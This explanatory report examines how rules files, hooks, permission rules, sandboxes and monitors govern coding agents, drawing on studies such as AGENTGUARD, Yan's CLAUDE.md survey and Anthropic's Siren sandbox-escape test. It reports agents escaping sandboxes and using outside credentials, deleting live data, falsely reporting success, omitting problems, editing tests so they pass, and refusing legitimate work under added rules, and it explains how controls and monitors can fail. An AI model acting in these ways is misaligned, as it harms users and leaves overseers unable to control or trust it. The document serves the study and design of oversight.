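Dos Santos and colleagues searched their 100 files for six common faults, which they call configuration smells, and found at least one in 91 files. A language model flagged contradictory instructions in 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of these. One project's file had a rule to put new components in packages/ui/components, but its steps for creating them used packages/components.

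Of the 16 files with confirmed contradictions, 13 (about 81%) had 200 lines or more. From these counts, roughly 31% of the long files contained a contradiction, compared with 5% of the shorter ones. The model may have missed some contradictions, but a higher rate in long files is expected because they contain more pairs of rules that could conflict.

It is less certain that such clutter makes an agent fail. In McMillan's experiment, neither a longer file nor a contradicting rule had a detectable effect, and the longest file tested was about the size of Meiklejohn's. Length alone is therefore a doubtful explanation for Claude's behaviour in Zabriskie.

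Accumulating lessons on a much larger scale can make an agent far less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues let an agent add lessons for 1,000 training steps on FiNER, a financial labelling task, without revising or deleting any. Its accuracy on separate tasks peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and fell to 6.85% by the end, when the playbook held 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens.

The agent had largely stopped giving usable answers. The share of responses with no final answer that the test could extract rose from 17.6% to 71.8%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that irrelevant and competing lessons made the instructions hard to follow. The length of the instructions may also explain the failures, and the run doesn't separate the two explanations. Few rules files are close to that size, but an agent that writes its own lessons can reach it without anyone noticing.

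### Why a quiet period proves little

A few weeks without trouble after a new rule look like success. But as the earlier example of 50 commits showed, occasional slips are to be expected even when a rule works well. At 99% adherence, the chance of at least one slip in 100 independent occasions is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An agent that commits code 20 times a day would make 100 commits within a week. To have only a 5% chance of breaking a commit rule at least once in those 100 commits, the agent would have to follow it about 99.95% of the time.

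It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit a rule that had no effect. Suppose an agent skips the tests on one commit in 20, and the developer adds a rule that changes nothing. The agent still has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of running the tests on all of the next 20 commits. The chance of a run without failures falls below 5% only when the run reaches 59 commits. People usually write a rule just after a failure, and if failures are rare, a quiet period is likely to follow whatever they write. They may then think the rule worked and feel let down when the failure returns, even though its rate never changed.

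Meiklejohn's post reports that Claude's memory prevented zero mistakes. Nobody could have observed that number directly, because a prevented mistake produces no incident. Measuring it would require the same before-and-after comparison as in the earlier testing example. Such comparisons are rare outside research, which is one reason the cycle can go on for months with useless and useful rules in the same file.

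### When added rules work

Rules have worked much better when people drew them from many failures and then tested them. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) started with 461 documented failures of coding agents on 282 tasks. Its system extracted what the agent did wrong in each, merged the findings that called for the same response, and produced 15 groups of instructions, about one for every 31 failures.

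Each rule has up to five parts: when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of work it belongs to. For example, one rule applies when the agent is asked to fix a bug that a failing test has exposed. The agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task asks for that, and should instead fix the program and rerun the test. A developer reacting to one incident might have written only "don't edit the login test". The longer rule also covers other tests and still allows the agent to correct a test that is wrong.

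Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 new tasks, running each task three times in each condition. Every task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Runs with abnormal behaviour, such as leaving the task's scope or making a false report | 69.0% | 26.7% |
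| Runs that handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Runs that completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Runs that refused or dropped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Runs that succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal behaviour fell sharply even though no software blocked any action, so the text of the rules must have had an effect. The rules raised the average price of a run by only 2.5%. The main drawback was that in nearly a fifth of the runs, the agent refused work it could safely have done. Some kinds of failure also persisted, and 33 of the 74 tasks that had gone wrong without the rules still went wrong with them.

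The comparison has weaknesses. Reviewers could see which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements. All runs used one software project, and the new tasks came from the same collection as the old ones, so the planted problems were probably similar. The system also gave the agent only the rules relevant to its current instruction, just before it acted. Agents in the earlier experiments did better with a reminder at the right moment, so timing may explain part of the gain. Dai and Wang did not compare the 15 general rules with many specific ones.

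They chose to state what the agent must not do partly because of *Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?* (2026). According to their summary, the paper found that prohibitions work better for coding agents than instructions on how to proceed. Huang and colleagues found that agents follow both kinds of rule about equally often, but the two findings are compatible because a rule can be easy to follow and still be bad advice. A prohibition leaves the agent free to choose a better method than the rule's author had in mind.

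Revising old lessons also helped in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Their full method lets a model rewrite, merge and delete playbook entries, so it can replace a failed lesson instead of adding another beside it, as the usual repair cycle does. The method also shows the model earlier failures of the same kind when it diagnoses a new one, and stores only failures confirmed by a check against the correct answer. On Formula, accuracy reached 80.5%, compared with 70.0% for a playbook that only grows. The gain on FiNER was about 6 points, to 59.7%.

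Added instructions have also reduced failures in a commercial product. OpenAI released the two models described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026. According to Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*, they failed to report problems, such as a missing file they were supposed to edit, more often than earlier models in two of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI then reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex.

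Meiklejohn saw the same kind of failure in Zabriskie, when an attempt to capture screenshots for the App Store failed twice and Claude then reported success. A developer in that position can write much the same instruction as OpenAI did. But OpenAI also had tests that produced the failure on demand, so it could add the instruction, rerun the tests and see whether the omissions became rarer.

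## Which rules can be enforced outside the prompt, and what does that change?

When an agent keeps breaking a rule, a developer can build the rule into the harness, the software that carries out the agent's actions. The model proposes each command and the harness runs it, so another program can inspect the command first.

### How a hook stops a command

Anthropic gives the example of a hook against destructive deletions in Claude Code.

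1. The model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. At this point the command is only text.
2. The harness looks for hooks that apply before a tool runs. It finds one for shell commands that start with "rm" and runs its script.
3. The script searches the proposed command for "rm -rf".
4. It finds a match and returns the decision "deny", with the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook".
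5. The harness does not run the command. It passes the reason to the model, which chooses another step. If the script had found no match, the harness would have handled the command as usual.

The script doesn't read the rules file or the conversation, so the command fails even if compaction has removed the user's instruction or the model treats temporary folders as exempt. It also fails if the deletion is harmless, as this one probably is, since /tmp holds temporary files.

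A permission rule is a simpler check that needs no script. The developer lists patterns for commands that the harness should refuse, allow or show to the user first. A rule can also deny a whole tool. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then removes the tool from the context, so the model never sees it.

A hook can also enforce a rule that requires an action. The developer whose agent committed untested code could add a hook that runs `npm test` before every commit and blocks the commit if a test fails. The agent would no longer have to remember the testing rule.

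### What each control replaces

Pinning a written rule keeps it in the context, but the agent still has to recognize when it applies and follow it. An enforced control doesn't depend on the rule being in the context or on the agent choosing to follow it. Something other than the agent must still determine whether the rule applies.

| Control | What it does | What settles whether a case is covered | Where it can fail |
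| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Permission rule | The harness refuses matching commands, files or websites | A pattern | The pattern is too narrow or too broad |
| Hook | A script inspects an action and can refuse it | The script's logic | The script has a bug or misses a case |
| Sandbox | The system limits which files and networks commands can reach | A boundary | Somebody sets it up wrongly, or the harm occurs inside it |
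| Confirmation step | The harness waits for a person's approval | A pattern, then the person | The person approves without reading |
| Narrow credential | An outside service refuses requests beyond the credential's powers | The credential's scope | The agent can reach a more powerful one |
| Required test | Work that fails the test can't go to the next stage | The test | The test doesn't detect the fault |
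| Branch protection | The code host refuses changes to the main version without a review or passing tests | The host's settings | The agent's account may override them |

The failures described earlier called for different controls. A confirmation step for deletions would have kept working in Summer Yue's inbox after compaction, because it doesn't depend on the summary. If the token at PocketOS had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the request to delete the volume. At SaaStr, a separate development database would have kept the agent's work away from live records. Branch protection would have helped Meiklejohn only if Claude's account had lacked administrator rights.

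Sandboxes enforce limits more firmly than permission rules do. A permission rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that it covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. For limits that must hold, the company recommends a sandbox, which restricts what any command can reach, however the agent writes it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument for keeping credentials out of the sandbox, since the agent can't leak credentials it has no access to.

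An enforced control can also back up a written rule. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a rule prevented about 73 of 100 mistakes. If a control caught 90% of the other 27, fewer than three would remain. The real result could be worse, because the control's author may not have foreseen the same unusual cases that the agent misreads.

### How many written rules have a matching control?

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), a study of 481 public CLAUDE.md files, found that most of the security rules developers write have no ready-made control. Yan extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". Yan then used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether breaking each one could cause a security or privacy harm and, if so, whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce it without extra code. The model classified 870 as security rules and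 matched 144 of them (16.6%) to a control.

Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180. On the strictest standard, only 4.4% of rules had a matching control (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%). That standard required the control to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and who must approve the action. On a looser standard, which only required the control to target the right command, path or domain, one practitioner's labels gave 14.3%. Yan summarises the range as about 4% to 16%.

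The strict figure is lower than the model's for two reasons. The practitioners accepted only 35% of the model's matches. The model had also missed about a third of the security rules, so there were more rules without a match than it had counted. By the practitioners' labels, 89.4% of the rules it flagged were security rules, and it had found 67.2% of all the security rules among the candidates. This gives

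(144 × 0.35) / (870 × 0.894 / 0.672) ≈ 50.4 / 1,157 ≈ 4.4%

The files are not a random sample. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. Of the repositories that contained security rules, 58% had no stars, the site's rough measure of popularity, so large, established projects may differ. The search for rule words also missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that one practitioner read in full. In a second collection of files, the model found matches for 25.1% of rules, but nobody checked its labels.

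The 4.4% also doesn't measure how many rules software could enforce, because Yan excluded hooks, which need code or rely on a model's judgement, and did not examine whether the projects had tests or branch protection. The model classified another 51.3% of the 870 rules as checkable with extra code, 20.8% as needing open-ended judgement, and 11.4% as depending on information the harness can't see. Nobody validated this breakdown, and Yan warns against treating the 51.3% as the share that code could really cover.

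These examples from Yan's files show what a built-in control can and cannot check.

| Rule | Matching control? | Reason |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| "Do not run rails credentials" | Yes | A permission rule can refuse that command |
| "Commit and push only when asked" | Yes | A permission rule can require approval for the git command |
| "Never commit secrets or tokens" | No | The controls check commands and paths, not the contents of a commit |
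| "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" | No | The command is the same whether or not there is a release |
| "Delete the team only after all members have shut down" | No | The harness can't see whether they have shut down |

A developer can't tell from a rule's wording whether a control exists for it. Rules with "never", "only", "must", "do not" and "always" matched controls at overlapping rates. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because a developer who writes a rule there gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. Yan suggests that the product show beside each rule whether anything enforces it, and log when the rule would have applied.

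### Rules that need judgement

A machine can check "Never push to main" because the rule names an action and a target and has no exceptions. "Never merge to main, only the user does that" depends on who is acting, which a pattern that matches the command can't detect, so the rule didn't count as a match under Yan's strict standard.

"Ask when unsure" is much harder to enforce, because the condition is the agent's own uncertainty. A developer can replace part of it with a fixed list of actions the agent must always ask about, such as deleting, publishing or paying. The agent will then ask even when the answer is obvious. A list that included storage volumes would have stopped the PocketOS agent, but no list can cover everything an agent might be confidently wrong about.

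A second model can also judge each action. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* distinguishes fixed rules from decisions that require judgement, which some Claude Code hooks pass to a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The agent can't overrule either check, but the reviewing model may also misread the case. In Anthropic's shop, the agent supervising Claudius ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

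Columbia University's DAPLab wants enforcement to cover this kind of rule too. In a post, the lab argues that coding agents often know what to do, but that their rules are "not binding". Drawing on work with the coding tool Cline, it describes agents that skip steps in their own plans, ignore a project's conventions, build on wrong assumptions and patch symptoms instead of causes. The lab suggests that the agent propose policies from the project and past conversations, extract those relevant to the current task, resolve conflicts, and enforce the result.

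In the post's examples, however, enforcement mostly means putting the policies at the top of the prompt, or telling the agent to test and tick off each step in a plan file. An agent can ignore either instruction, so neither enforces the rules. They may still help, since *AGENTGUARD* reduced failures by supplying relevant rules just before the agent acted, but DAPLab reports one developer's experience and no measurements. Some of the rules in its examples are also hard to enforce. A script can refuse a commit if the tests fail, but it can't easily tell whether a bug fix addresses the cause.

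### Written rules and checks in the same test

The closest thing to a measured comparison is Anthropic's Siren test. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports results for six Claude models, run in more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards of the released products. The agent gets a routine system administration task in a sandbox with a deliberate flaw. Something outside the sandbox, such as a credential, would help it finish, but nothing in the task authorises it to leave.

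Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) says the test distinguishes between looking or reaching outside, using what is there, and "misaligned use", which no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. The four newest models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in 0.6% to 1.6%. Among older models, the rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

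The researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt, which cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. One rule told the agent to stop and report when the task needed access it didn't have. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the newest models still reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter.

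This is strong evidence that clear text can prevent forbidden actions, at least when it names the boundaries, gives the agent an alternative and appears in every request. Yan cites a smaller result that also supports this, from a review in which removing one sentence about scope raised an agent's out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

Monitors can check an agent's actions before they run. In *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, Cross (2026) reports that monitors based on auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of misaligned uses in offline replays, where they judged recorded actions. This doesn't prove that monitors work better than written rules, because the figures for rules include every attempt to reach outside, while the figures for monitors include only misaligned use. The rate of false alarms also matters, because a monitor that refused every command would score 100%.

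The researchers also combined the written rules, auto mode and tools for reporting flaws in the sandbox. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* reports that misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and from 25.8% to 0.1% for Mythos 5. The drop for Mythos 5 is more informative because the newest models had little room to improve.

Siren doesn't compare a fixed-logic hook with the same rule written in a file. Dhuri's gate blocked every forbidden request that reached it, but agents made only five such requests. A better experiment would give one group of agents a written rule, a second group a hook and a third group both, then count the mistakes prevented and the legitimate actions blocked in each group.

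### What enforcement costs

Controls can block work that the developer wants done. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require approval, then rules that allow an action, and applies the first match. If a developer denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a narrower rule that allows the agent to list stored files has no effect. The developer has to write the denial more narrowly, which risks leaving out a command that should be blocked. A written rule is more flexible, because the agent can recognise a harmless exception.

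Confirmation steps take up people's attention. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic recognises approval fatigue, in which people who get constant requests pay less attention to what they approve. As an illustration, if one request in 1,000 were dangerous and a developer got 50 a day, the developer would approve harmless requests for about 20 working days, on average, before a dangerous one appeared. Sandboxes reduce the number of requests by letting the agent work freely within set limits. Claude Code can also save an approval for a type of command so that it doesn't ask again in later sessions, but a careless approval then lasts too.

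No set of controls covers everything. Permission to connect to a website applies to the whole site, not just the operation the user had in mind. An agent allowed to use a site for research might therefore also be able to submit a form there, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its false police tip. Anthropic also finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often past restrictions "nobody thought to write down". The limits are therefore still necessary even when a model makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

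Controls also need maintenance, and a badly configured one may fail without warning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

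Such errors are easy to make. One entry in Yan's reference table said that a setting restricts which folders the agent can access, when it actually gives access to more. Another said that a list of permitted websites blocks all others, which is true only if the developer also turns on a stricter setting. Neither error changed Yan's results, but a developer who made the second one could wrongly believe that unlisted websites were blocked. A simple way to check whether a block works is to try the forbidden action in a safe test project.

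A more basic objection is that a control stops an action without teaching the agent anything lasting. The refusal and its reason stay in context for the rest of the session unless compaction removes them, but an agent in the next session may propose the same command again. The agent still makes the mistake, though the control prevents the damage. Each refusal also wastes a step, and if the message doesn't explain the control's purpose, the agent may treat the refusal as a technical fault to fix.

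A short written rule is therefore useful alongside the control, to explain what the limit is for and what to do instead. Claude Code also lets a user add a comment when refusing an action. The model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working, whereas a refusal without a comment usually ends the turn.

A hook can also record every refusal, which a rules file can't. If it refused 40 commits in March and 5 in April, out of a similar number of attempts, the agent's behaviour has improved. The developer can therefore test a new written rule while the hook still blocks the mistakes.

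### Training as a third option

Model developers can also change what an agent tends to do before anyone gives it a rule. In a test closely resembling Siren, with more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 39% of cases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the figure was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. These rates count any use of the outside material, so they are higher than the rates of misaligned use. Most tasks could not be finished without leaving the sandbox, so a well-behaved agent often had to leave its task incomplete.

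Training probably caused much of the improvement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic added training against crossing boundaries to the examples models learn from and to some of the simulated tasks they practise on. O'Rahilly told Wired that this training could be a main reason for the change, but Anthropic says it doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. The company saw that model's use of outside material fall during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

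The decline in ordinary use may be smaller. In 43% to 67% of Siren scenarios, the four newest models voiced suspicion that they were being tested, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic can't tell whether the suspicion makes the models more careful or training produced both. It also says the rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Training suits a general habit, such as stopping to report a missing permission, because nearly every user wants it. It can't put one team's rules into a model that thousands of teams share. Django and Flask, for instance, have opposite rules about issue numbers in commit messages, so a model trained to always include the number would break one project's rule. A spending limit may be private, and it may change next week. A team with access to a model's weights could train an adapter for its own rules, but it would have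 to retrain the adapter whenever the rules or the model changed. Even then, the adapter would only make compliance more likely and wouldn't block violations.

Better training may still make local rules more effective. With the same six rules in the system prompt, the newest Claude models reached outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. The newer models were already more cautious without the rules, which explains part of the gap. To measure the rest, researchers could give old and new models an arbitrary local rule that neither would follow by default, such as McMillan's "// @tracked" comment.
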